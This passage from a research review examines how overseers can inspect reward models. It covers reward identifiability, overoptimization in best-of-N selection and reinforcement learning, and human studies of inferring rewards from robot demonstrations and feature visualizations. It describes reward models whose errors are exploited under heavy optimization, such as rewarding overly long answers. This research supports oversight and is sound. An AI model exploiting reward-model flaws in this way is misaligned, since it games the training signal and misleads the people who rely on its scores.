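A reward function with weights of 2 and 1 ranks every pair of replies exactly as one with weights of 4 and 2 does, so no collection of rankings can reveal the scale of the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out which differences between reward functions each kind of evidence leaves open, even with unlimited data. Noisy choices reveal more than perfect rankings. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people choose the better reply more often when the gap in reward is wider, so the frequencies of their choices reveal the size of the gap. This works only if people's mistakes follow that formula.

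An overseer can read the reward model's scale off the printed scores. The scale has no effect if a developer picks the top-scoring reply, but it matters in reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty. Doubling the scores leaves the examples unchanged but makes training push harder towards them.

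A reward model trained on preferences can also add any constant to its scores for a prompt without changing its predicted preferences, because annotators only compare replies to the same prompt. If it added 50 points to every reply to prompts about cooking, a search for the highest-scoring replies across all prompts would return replies about cooking, and the overseer might infer a preference for the subject that has no effect on training. Comparing replies to the same prompt avoids this mistake.

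For agents that act over many steps, there is a subtler ambiguity called potential-based shaping. Assign any number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where a is the action and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this change never alters which behaviour is optimal. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change is safe in every environment.

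A robot carries a parcel from a shop across a bridge to a house and earns 10 points on arrival. Suppose γ = 1, the bridge has a potential of 6, and the shop and the house each have a potential of 0. The robot now earns 6 points for reaching the bridge and 10 − 6 = 4 for reaching the house, which still adds up to 10. The potentials cancel along any other route too, so an overseer who sees only complete trips from the shop and their exact totals cannot tell the two reward functions apart.

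Shorter clips can distinguish the original reward from the shaped one, because a clip that ends on the bridge scores 0 under the original and 6 under the shaped reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between fragments of any length determine the whole reward function, except its values on transitions that can't happen. But short clips can also cause false alarms. An overseer who sees a high score for a robot standing on a bridge may report a flaw, even though an agent trained on complete trips would go on to the house.

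An overseer who sees only an agent's behaviour, and no scores, can learn less about the reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows exactly how much remains undetermined for agents that favour better actions without always taking the best one. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by a redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes that keeps the average the same. Suppose a road is clear half the time and blocked the other half. A reward of 10 for clear and 0 for blocked leads to the same choices as a reward of 5 for each. If roadworks then block the road 90% of the time, taking it is worth 1 on average under the first reward function and 5 under the second. Scored examples of both outcomes would have revealed the difference beforehand, which is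 a good reason to inspect the reward model as well as the agent.

### Why errors collect at the top

Besides learning which function the reward model computes, the overseer wants to know where that function departs from what people value. The way a search selects examples strongly affects which departures the overseer finds.

Suppose a reply's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent standard normal variables (average 0, standard deviation 1). The largest of 1,000 standard normal values is about 3.24 on average. The score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 replies scores about 1.41 × 3.24 ≈ 4.6 on average. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that, about 2.3. Across all the replies, the average error is zero, and only about one reply in a hundred has an error as large as 2.3. Selecting the highest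 score favors replies with large positive errors because those errors raise the score.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the general formula for how much the best of N candidates is overestimated:

overestimate = √(V(1 − λ)) × m(N).

Here V is the variance of the error, λ is the share of the score's variance that comes from quality, and m(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normals. With V = 1, λ = 0.5 and N = 1,000, the result is again 2.3. By the same reasoning, low-reward examples tend to be better than their scores imply.

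However, an overseer would probably not notice this kind of error, because a reply with a quality of 2.3 is better than about 99% of replies and so looks excellent. Its score is too high, but the overseer has no independent scale to check it against. This error is also fairly harmless in training, since quality keeps rising with the score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that something worse can happen. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and then optimized against the smaller ones. In some runs they picked the best of up to 60,000 replies, and in others they used reinforcement learning. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For the best of n replies, the large model's score followed

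R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selection has moved from the language model's ordinary replies, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/2β. This pattern, in which further optimization makes the true result worse, is called overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't explain the fall, and attribute it mainly to the search moving outside the range of replies the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring answers higher as they get longer, without limit, and optimization then produces answers that are far too long. An overseer can see this kind of error because the high-reward example is visibly bad.

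A model can be accurate on ordinary cases and still be wrong about the option it ranks highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a simple linear model that is accurate, stable and well calibrated, yet the treatment it ranks best, which lies where data are sparse, has no benefit. Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods that train directly on preferences, and finds that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length.

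More data helps slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that in a simplified model the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far training may move from the original model. Raising K well beyond log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range tested, raises √log M by only about 40%. The paper's experiments, with up to 8,192 replies per prompt, fit this form closely, although they again used a large reward model in place of people.

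### Flaws, or a distorted picture

Extreme examples may therefore be the right place to look for flaws. Training pushes towards high scores, so an error among high-scoring replies will influence the trained system, whereas an error among mediocre ones may never matter. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Whether or Where?* that if a developer picks the highest-scoring of 64 replies, about half of the picks come from the top 1% of scores. A defect confined to that 1% would barely change an average over all replies.

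One could also conclude that extreme examples misrepresent the model. Suppose the scores of correct answers have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while those of wrong answers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one scores higher 71% of the time. Among a thousand of each, though, the best correct answer scores about 4.2 on average and the best wrong one about 4.9, so an overseer who saw only the top answers would think that the model usually scores wrong answers higher. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that in such a case the averages decide whether the top answer is correct in small samples, and the spreads decide it in large ones.

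Both conclusions are correct. The top answers show what heavy optimization would produce, while random pairs show how the reward model judges ordinary answers. How much the two differ depends on how the model's errors are distributed. Gui and colleagues show that with normally distributed errors, picking the highest-scoring reply from more candidates keeps improving quality. If errors are occasionally enormous, the quality of the pick eventually falls back to that of a random reply, and it can fall below that if the worst replies have the most variable errors.

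To see how common such failures are, Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct at least as often as average, so top scores are usually reliable under mild optimization. The six exceptions were all in programming. With one of these models, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as their measure of the top scores at predicting where limiting the number of candidates would help.

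A gradient-based search optimizes much harder than picking the best of 32, so it can find flaws that no sample of that size would contain, including many that training would never reach. The overseer can judge the danger better from examples found with increasing amounts of search: a few random pairs, the best of 10, the best of 1,000, and the result of the full search. A flaw visible in the best of 10 is urgent, while one that appears only in the full search matters if training will push that far. That depends on the system being trained, as Lyu and colleagues found with exposure.

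### Choosing examples in order to teach

High-reward examples are chosen for their scores, not for how well they teach. In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the right answer picks examples from which a particular learner will infer it. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) apply this to reward functions that are weighted sums of features. They look for the smallest set of demonstrations from which a learner can infer weights that lead to the right behaviour.

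If an expert takes action a where b was possible, the learner can conclude that

w · (μₐ − μ_b) ≥ 0,

where w is the list of weights and μₐ and μ_b list how much of each feature the agent can expect to collect after each action. Every such inequality cuts away half of the possible weights. The algorithm works out all the cuts that define the right behaviour and discards the redundant ones. It then repeatedly adds the demonstration that supplies the most missing cuts. In a small grid of white and grey cells, one demonstration shows that grey is no better than white but leaves open that they are equal. A demonstration from a different starting cell settles the question by itself.

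In 20 random grids with eight features, the algorithm chose about 17 single-step demonstrations on average and took about one second per grid. The learner then picked a wrong action in 0.7% of states. An earlier method, which picks demonstrations to shrink the volume of the remaining weights, stopped after about 8 demonstrations, and the learner picked a wrong action in 19% of states, even with nearly three hours of computing.

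Ties are one reason the earlier method fails. In the flattery example, the tie between (3, 1, 0) and (2, 3, 0) restricts the three weights to the plane w1 = 2w2 and leaves the weight of flattery, w3, free. A plane has no volume, so the method would measure no remaining uncertainty. Adding the tie between (3, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) gives w1 = w2 + w3, and the two ties together fix the ratios at 2 : 1 : 1. The high-reward example then fixes the signs. Three well-chosen items are therefore enough for a perfect reasoner who knows that flattery is one of the features.

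That condition limits what machine teaching can do for reward models. Brown and Niekum's teacher is given the features and their true weights, but a neural reward model comes with no such list. Someone would first have to identify the features that matter, in terms the overseer also uses, and by then they would have found most of the flaws.

Their work also shows that a learner gains from knowing how the teacher picked the examples. They built a learner that assumes its demonstrations are informative and works out what a good teacher would have shown under each candidate reward. If a teacher shows a single path through three kinds of cell and nothing to suggest a preference between two of them, this learner infers that the two are worth the same. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned from fewer demonstrations than a standard learner. The inference is sound only if someone chose the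 examples to teach. A search for high-reward clips leaves things out by accident, and an overseer who interpreted a clip in this way would read meaning into those omissions. Anyone who presents such clips should therefore explain how the search selected them.

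## Experiments in which people infer a reward from behaviour

The learners in machine teaching are algorithms that draw every valid conclusion from an example. Roboticists have also used examples to teach people. Participants watch a robot or a simulated car, infer which reward it is optimizing, and predict what it will do in a new situation. These experiments test whether people infer the right objective from faithful examples, though none of them used a reward model trained on human approval.

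In most of these experiments, a clip shows the best possible behaviour under a reward function that the experimenters wrote. The experimenters choose where the obstacles are, and a program finds the highest-scoring actions from there, so each clip is a high-reward example for a fixed scene.

### Teaching people a car's driving style

Huang and colleagues simulated a three-lane highway with a self-driving car and one other car. The self-driving car's reward was a weighted sum of five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, deviation from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal. With these weights, the car was not overly cautious around other cars. The researchers varied the self-driving car's goal and the other car's position and speed to produce 21,216 scenes. In most scenes the other car wasn't in the way, so the driving showed little about the reward. In the rest,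 the self-driving car had to choose between two strategies.

| Situation | One strategy | The other strategy |
|---|---|---|
| It must merge right, and the other car is in the right lane | Speed up and merge in front | Slow down and merge behind |
| The other car is ahead in the same lane | Stay behind it | Change lanes and pass |
| The other car is behind in the same lane | Change lanes | Speed up |

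An exact reasoner can identify the reward weights from one well-chosen scene. Each setting of the weights leads to a slightly different best path, so the reasoner can use the path shown to rule out every setting except the true one. A person watching the same scene sees only a car merging in front of another car.

Huang and colleagues therefore modelled viewers who can't measure paths exactly. In the model that eventually worked best, the viewer imagines the path that each candidate objective would produce and discards the candidate if that path is too far from the one on screen. The distance is an average over the T moments of the clip:

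d = (1/T) × Σ ‖sₜ(candidate) − sₜ(seen)‖,

where sₜ is the state of the car at moment t. Suppose three candidate objectives would have put the car 0, 0.4 and 6 metres from the observed path on average, and the cut-off is 1 metre. An exact reasoner keeps only the first candidate. The modelled viewer keeps the first two, so the program has to find another scene where those two lead to visibly different driving. Other models gave distant candidates less weight instead of discarding them, compared the rewards of the paths instead of their positions, or assumed that viewers notice only which strategy the car chose.

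For each model, a program chose up to ten scenes, each time adding the one that most increased the modelled viewer's belief in the true weights. The researchers recruited 191 people online and showed each person the scenes chosen for one of six models, one exact and five approximate. They excluded 30 people who could not name the car's two possible goals afterwards, which left 161. In each of six new scenes, participants saw four paths, picked the one that best matched the car's style, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for each answer was the confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong.

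The number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03). The number varied only between groups, which also differed in how the examples were chosen, so an extra example might still help an individual viewer. But showing more examples did not make up for choosing them badly. Most of the approximate models did little better than the exact one, even though they showed more examples.

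The best approximate model beat the exact one (p = 0.025, so a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the two taught equally well). But Huang and colleagues picked this model as the best of five after seeing the scores, which makes the result look stronger than it is.

They also recruited 33 people, of whom they kept 28, to watch the car in eight random scenes, as if they had ridden in it for a while. People scored higher with the best model's scenes than with the random ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). People seemed to learn less from the one scene chosen for an exact reasoner than from the random scenes.

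### The error that one-sided examples cause

Participants usually did well on a test scene if they had already seen the car use the strategy needed in that scene. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither. People who had seen the car merge in front but never behind tended to assume that it always merges in front.

The participants treated an example of a trade-off as a rule. An exact reasoner would not make this mistake, because merging in front once, when there was plenty of room, is compatible with merging behind when there isn't.

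To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues counted "helpful" examples for each strategy. The count was the number of times participants had seen the strategy or, if they had never seen it, minus the number of times they had seen the opposite strategy. This count had a correlation of 0.83 with test scores, compared with 0.03 for the plain number of examples. The 0.83 is probably too high, because the researchers found the pattern in the same data that they used to calculate the correlation, but the contrast is large.

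They then changed the program to add scenes with strategies it had not yet shown, once the modelled viewer would learn little from further scenes. They recruited another 63 people and kept 53. Those who saw this fuller set scored significantly higher than those who had seen random scenes (p = 0.049). Randomly chosen scenes that covered all the strategies did not produce a significant gain (p = 0.159). The researchers note that they did not correct for testing several hypotheses, and the 0.049 result would not be significant after a correction. The evidence that people overgeneralize is stronger than the evidence that this program prevents it.

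Huang and colleagues suggest that people may copy the behaviour they saw without inferring an objective. Or people may first decide which strategy the car will use and then which path it will take, in which case they need an example of every strategy.

A search for high-reward examples can produce a one-sided set because it keeps returning to whatever scores highest. Suppose a reward model for a chatbot favours long replies to requests for advice and short replies to factual questions. If the top-scoring replies are all long pieces of advice, an overseer may well conclude that the model always rewards length, and then report a flaw that doesn't exist or try to correct the model in the wrong place. Running a separate search for each kind of prompt, and including a case where the short reply wins, would help. But someone has to know which kinds to separate. Huang and colleagues could list every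 strategy in advance because only a few were possible on their highway.

### Demonstrations that contradict what the viewer expects

A delivery robot loses 1 point for every step and 3 points for crossing mud. In one demonstration, it walks two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, so a viewer can infer that the penalty for mud is larger than the penalty for two steps. The viewer might now expect it to walk four extra steps to avoid mud elsewhere. The most useful next demonstration is one where the robot crosses the mud rather than walk four extra steps, because this shows that the penalty for mud is smaller than the penalty for four steps.

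Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a program that selects demonstrations by sampling reward weights the viewer might still believe in, working out the path each implies, and picking the demonstration that rules out the most of these weights. The counterfactual in the title is the path the viewer expected. They compared it with a program that considers only paths that depart from the robot's own by a single action. Those paths often don't match anything a person would expect, such as a robot avoiding the mud at first and then walking through it.

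The study had 216 participants, recruited online, 4 of whom were removed as outliers. Participants learned three tasks on small grids, with five to seven demonstrations for each. The instructions named the three features that affected the reward, but abstract shapes and colours stood in for things like mud so that participants couldn't use common sense to guess the weights. Participants then drew the robot's best path in six new grids per task, and only an optimal path counted as correct.

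The researchers took the weights a viewer might still believe in and predicted how hard each test would be from the proportion that lead to the correct path. The prediction was good, with people solving 86% of the easy tests, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. They were also less confident on harder tests (a rank correlation of −0.36), so they had some idea of when they were guessing.

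The counterfactual method raised accuracy from 37% to 44% on hard tests (p = 0.048) but lowered it from 90% to 83% on easy tests (p = 0.002). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.49). People who saw the counterfactual demonstrations reported more mental effort, replayed them slightly more often, and took longer over the tests.

Half of the participants in each group saw demonstrations that introduced the features gradually, starting with how two of them trade off. The gradual order made no significant difference on average, but the breakdown by group suggests where the loss on easy tests came from.

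| How the program chose demonstrations | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-action alternatives | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Single-action alternatives, gradual | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Viewer's expectations | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Viewer's expectations, gradual | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Only the group that saw surprising demonstrations without a gradual introduction did badly on easy tests. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few demonstrations were so far from what people expected that they were hard to absorb. High-reward examples that reveal a flaw are also likely to be surprising, so an overseer who sees them without a gradual introduction may misunderstand even simple things about the reward model.

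For each task, every group's demonstrations ruled out the same proportion of the possible weights, so a perfect reasoner would have learned the same amount from each set. The differences in the table come from how people process examples, which can't be predicted by calculating how much information the examples contain. Even the best group failed more than half of the hard tests, although its members knew the three relevant features and could replay the demonstrations.

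### Correcting a robot's wrong path

Teachers sometimes ask pupils to find the mistake in a worked solution, and some classroom studies have found that this helps pupils remember the material. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, used this method to teach people robot policies. Thirty-nine people learned two grid tasks from correct demonstrations, with practice questions in between. The 14 people in the control group predicted the robot's path, and 13 others predicted it and explained their reasoning. The remaining 12 saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, and then drew and explained the right one. Everyone took a test immediately afterwards, and 30 took a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

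The type of practice question had no significant effect on the number of correct paths in either test (p = 0.53 and p = 0.87). It accounted for about 3.5% of the variation between participants in the first test, by the usual calculation from the test statistic. It also did not significantly affect how much reward people's wrong answers would have lost.

Narayan reports in the abstract that the wrong examples and the written explanations improved retention. Both of those groups got slightly better between the tests while the control group got slightly worse, but neither measure of this change was significant (p = 0.59 and p = 0.23). Only 8 to 12 people per group took the second test, and Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 per group and perhaps 40.

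These wrong paths are the closest thing in this research to low-reward examples, but Narayan chose them to target likely misunderstandings, using the most common mistakes people made in an earlier study. The lowest-scoring path on a grid would probably be aimless wandering through mud, which nobody expects from the robot.

Narayan's participants also explained their reasoning in writing. Two coders sorted 363 explanations and agreed on 78% of those both had read. Of the 25 people who had to write explanations, 15 mostly wrote about costs and trade-offs, for example that a detour to a green shape was "not worth it". Two mostly copied earlier demonstrations, and the rest restated the goal, described how confused or confident they felt, or fitted no category. Those who reasoned about costs generally predicted the robot's path best. With groups this small, it is unclear whether reasoning about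 costs helps or whether people who are good at the task tend to reason that way. The explanations do show that many people attempt the kind of inference the proposal relies on.

In pilot sessions, participants often rated a practice question as more informative if it confirmed what they already believed. In the main study, participants rated the wrong examples no higher than ordinary practice. An overseer who keeps the clips that feel most informative might therefore discard the ones that would correct a mistaken belief.

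### What a robot's questions reveal

A robot arm is learning to put away dishes. It has learned from its owner's answers to stack them, but not how high to carry them. It now shows the owner two movements and asks which is better. One stays low and stacks the dishes, while the other stays high and puts them down in the wrong place. The robot will learn a lot about height from the answer, but an onlooker will think it still hasn't learned to stack.

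Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, use this example to argue that a question shows people what the robot has learned as well as collecting information from them. They assume that people expect the variation in a question to match the robot's uncertainty. In their model, the probability of a question Q, given what the robot has learned, is proportional to

exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − (μ, σ)‖²).

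Here μ and σ are the average and spread of each feature in the behaviour that the robot would currently choose, and μ_Q and σ_Q are those for the movements in the question. For example, with stacking error and height measured from 0 to 1, a robot might have μ = (0, 0.5) and σ = (0, 0.3). A question in which both movements stack the dishes, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, matches exactly and gets a value of 1. If the higher movement instead has a stacking error of 1, the average and spread of the error both rise to 0.5, and the value falls to exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. The viewer would then think it somewhat more likely that the robot is still unsure about stacking.

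In an online survey, 50 people watched questions chosen to be as revealing as possible and rated how well the robot understood each of three preferences. They correctly gave lower ratings to the preferences the robot was uncertain about than to the ones it had learned (p < 0.001). Another 50 people did equally well whether each question showed the state of all the preferences or just one.

The researchers then compared two robots in person. The informative robot asked the questions that would teach it most, while the balanced robot weighed learning against showing people what it had learned. In a sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented both robots from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve questions, the ten participants could tell that the balanced robot had learned the other two preferences but not the cup. With the informative robot, they were unsure about all three. In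 a stacking task, the same participants could stop answering questions and deploy the robot whenever they thought it was ready. The robots were typically ready after two to four questions. Participants deployed the balanced robot after about six, but never trusted the informative robot enough to deploy it and answered all twelve questions.

Ten people is a small sample, and every robot in the stacking task learned what its user wanted, so nobody could have deployed a bad one by mistake. The hidden gap in the sorting task is more relevant to reward models because participants had to detect it from behaviour alone, and they did, although they already knew that the cup was one of three things to check.

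ReQueST's disagreement search resembles the purely informative robot. The clips it finds may vary in many ways unrelated to the disagreement, so an overseer may think the model is uncertain about all of those differences. Showing two clips that differ only in the feature on which the copies of the model disagree would be clearer.

### Watching a flaw or hearing its name

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) comes closest of these studies to showing people a high-reward example from a flawed reward function. A real robot arm had to carry a mug upright, close to the table, away from a laptop and away from people. The researchers first gave it demonstrations that neglected one of these objectives, so it learned a faulty reward function. Twelve people then gave it further demonstrations by moving the arm by hand.

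Each participant gave demonstrations under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first moved according to the faulty reward function. In the third, it named the neglected objective, for example by saying it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop. The researchers made sure it always named the right objective, so this condition shows what a correct explanation can achieve but doesn't test automatic diagnosis. Participants had heard all four objectives beforehand, and each condition covered two neglected objectives, with three demonstrations for each.

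When the robot named the objective it was getting wrong, nearly everyone reported concentrating on it. When people watched the robot's movement instead, they often misidentified the problem and concentrated on something else, even though they had only four objectives to choose from and knew all of them. This counts against the proposal, but each participant saw only one movement for each flaw, and an overseer could ask for several and compare them.

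The effect on the robot's learning is less clear. The true reward of the behaviour it preferred rose by 0.021 after explanations, but fell by 0.016 after people watched the movement and by 0.018 with no guidance (p < 0.001 for the overall difference). All three changes are small on the normalized scale. The advantage came mainly from the extra weight the learning algorithm gave to the named objective. Merker and colleagues applied this weighting only in the explanation condition, because that was the only one in which they knew what people were paying attention to. When they applied it in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

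Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the movement, and two preferred no guidance. One of those who preferred watching said that seeing the path "the robot thought was best" made its flaws easier to find and correct, but this doesn't show that the participant had found the right flaw.

### Stating the reward outright

An explanation can also describe the whole reward function instead of naming one objective. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared a broad range of explanation techniques for reward functions of different complexity. Giving people the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity. Abstractions, which summarise the reward function in coarser terms, were the next most effective. As the number of features increased, people understood the reward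 less well and their workload rose. Giving them all or nearly all of the reward information also increased their workload, while abstractions reduced it for the more complex functions.

Their earlier plan for this research, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), distinguishes explanations that describe the reward's features from those that show behaviour. It proposes showing people the best and worst trajectories under a reward function, which is much like showing high- and low-reward examples. It contains no results, and like the other work described here, it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features.

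*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) presents a method for automatically generating abstractions that are as informative and as simple as possible. In the experiments, more informative abstractions improved understanding, and more complex ones increased workload. The right balance depends on the situation. Sanneman's thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), emphasises that an abstraction has to suit the task and the user.

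In the thesis, Sanneman also devised four measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward function matches an agent's, tried them on people, and analysed which scores rose and fell together. There were two underlying components: agreement about the features and their weights, and agreement about the behaviour that the reward leads to. The tests in the driving and grid experiments measure only the second. Someone might predict a robot's path by copying similar clips without knowing which features matter, and would fail when the situation changed. Someone who knew the exact weights might still be unable to work out the best path.

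Lee and colleagues use the latter difficulty to argue for demonstrations, and cite an earlier study which suggests that people understand a robot better when demonstrations accompany the numbers. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) likewise found that explanations worked best together. In that study, 124 people who were not experts in reinforcement learning received one, both or neither of two aids: a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's decision, and a bar chart that splits the expected reward into its components. Only the people who had both understood the agent significantly better than those who had neither.

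The direct method did best in these comparisons, but it can't be used on a neural reward model, which has no short list of weights to print.

### What carries over to reward models

The rewards in these experiments had only a few features, which the experimenters usually named in advance. Participants had to work out how much each one mattered. High-reward examples are more useful for discovering a feature that nobody had thought of, but none of the experiments tested whether people would notice one.

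The linear rewards also made the task easier. If mud carries the same penalty as three steps in one grid, it does in every grid, so what people learn from one clip applies to all of them. In a neural reward model, the effect of length or tone can depend on the prompt. The overgeneralization that Huang and colleagues observed would probably cause more mistakes with such a model, because there are more exceptions to miss.

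The choice of scenes also matters. Huang and colleagues selected scenes that forced the car to make a trade-off, which required knowing the true weights. A search free to choose both the scene and the actions would have avoided such trade-offs. The other car's presence could only lower the reward, so the highest-scoring clip would show the car cruising towards its goal on an almost empty highway, where aggressive and cautious drivers behave alike. The lowest-scoring clip would probably show the car weaving right beside the other car, which nearly any objective would penalize. To learn how a reward model handles a trade-off, an overseer should fix a scene that contains one and let the search change only the actions.

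An overseer has some advantages over the participants in these experiments. The participants saw behaviour without scores, while an overseer can compare the scores of two clips. Lee and colleagues also disguised the objects in their grids, as did Narayan, so that participants could not rely on common sense. An overseer who sees a car drive across grass knows that something is wrong without estimating any weights. But Merker and colleagues' participants also had meaningful objects and a clear idea of good behaviour, and they still often picked the wrong objective to correct. It may be easy to notice that a clip looks bad, but it is harder to work out which part of the reward made it score highly, and a developer needs to know that to fix the model.

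## Experiments in which people read synthesized images

The robots and simulated cars in those experiments had rewards with a handful of named features. Other researchers have tested whether people can learn from inputs that a program generates from a neural network, where nobody starts with a list of features. Most of the networks were image classifiers rather than reward models, but the experiments also compared generated examples with real ones picked from a dataset, a comparison that matters for the proposal.

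### How feature visualization works

An image classifier contains thousands of units. Each unit outputs a number, its activation, in response to some pattern in the image, such as curved edges or fur. In most of these studies, a unit is a channel, a small filter that the network applies at every position in the image, and its activation is the filter's average output over all positions.

Feature visualization generates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. The idea dates from 2009, and the version that most of the human studies tested comes from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*. The program starts with random noise and searches in the same way as ReQueST, except that it changes the pixels of an image x to raise the unit's activation a(x):

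x_new = x + η∇a(x),

where ∇a(x) lists how much each pixel affects the activation and η sets the size of the step. If brightening one pixel raises the activation and brightening another lowers it, the program brightens the first and darkens the second. Repeating this many times is gradient ascent.

Gradient ascent alone produces noise and fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but do not resemble anything. Researchers therefore add regularization, constraints that push the image towards something recognizable. The program can penalize sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. It can shift, rotate or resize the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns robust to these changes remain. Or it can search only among images that a generator trained on real photographs can produce. Olah and colleagues place these methods on a scale from unconstrained search to picking photographs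 from a dataset. Stronger constraints give more realistic images, but with a trained generator it is hard to know which parts of the image come from the network under study and which from the generator. ReQueST's realism penalty involves a similar trade-off.

The main argument for generating images is that doing so separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. For example, eyes in photographs usually appear with the rest of a face, so photographs may not show whether a unit responds to eyes or to faces, while a generated image could show eyes alone.

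A single generated image can mislead too. For one unit, the search produced something like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. When Olah and colleagues added a term that pushed several images to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. It also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

A search for a high-reward example maximizes the reward model's final score rather than the activation of an internal unit. That score is supposed to match human approval, so an overseer can look at the example and say that the model is wrong. Units inside a classifier have no intended meaning, except in the last layer, where each unit stands for a class such as "feather". Experiments on the other units can therefore test whether people learn what a unit responds to, but not whether they would recognise a flaw.

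### Generated images against photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict what activates single units in a convolutional neural network (CNN), a common kind of image classifier. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, and had to choose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The reference images were either all generated with Olah and colleagues' method or all photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled dataset. In a control condition, participants saw no reference images.

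The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with generated images and 92% of the time with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs, they were also highly confident much more often, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that participants did better with them.

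Guessing alone gives 50% accuracy, which makes the difference look smaller than it is. If participants guess whenever they don't know the answer, an accuracy of p means they know it on a fraction 2p − 1 of trials, which is 64% with generated images and 84% with photographs.

In a second experiment, with 23 people, the researchers varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, participants chose correctly 64% of the time if it was generated and 73% if it was a photograph. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they chose correctly 72% of the time if the images were generated and 91% if they were photographs, so the extra photographs helped more than the extra generated images. Three participants also stressed that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. These results support showing an overseer several examples at a time,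 with low-reward ones beside high-reward ones.

Experts, who knew feature visualization or at least this type of network, did no better than lay people (p = 0.44). Performance also did not differ significantly between units the researchers picked at random and units they chose because they seemed especially easy to interpret. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the generated images were, and a few found them exhausting.

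Borowski and colleagues designed the test to make accuracy as high as possible. The two photographs came from opposite extremes, and participants learned after each trial whether they had been right. The reference photographs also had the advantage of resembling the test photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that people want to know how a network responds to natural inputs. That is reasonable for a classifier, which mostly receives ordinary photographs.

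### Predicting the effect of covering a patch

If generated images isolate what causes a unit to activate, they should help people predict how its activation changes when part of an image is covered. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 50 online participants in each of five conditions. Participants saw nine reference images and two copies of a photograph. One copy had a square covering the part where it reduced the unit's activation most, and the other had a square where it reduced activation least. Participants chose the copy that they thought activated the unit more. For example, someone who has worked out that a unit responds to eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

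Accuracy was about 68% with generated images and 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of the two, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Without reference images it was 60%, and only this condition differed significantly from the others. Low effort by participants is unlikely to explain these results, because the two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher.

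| Test | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
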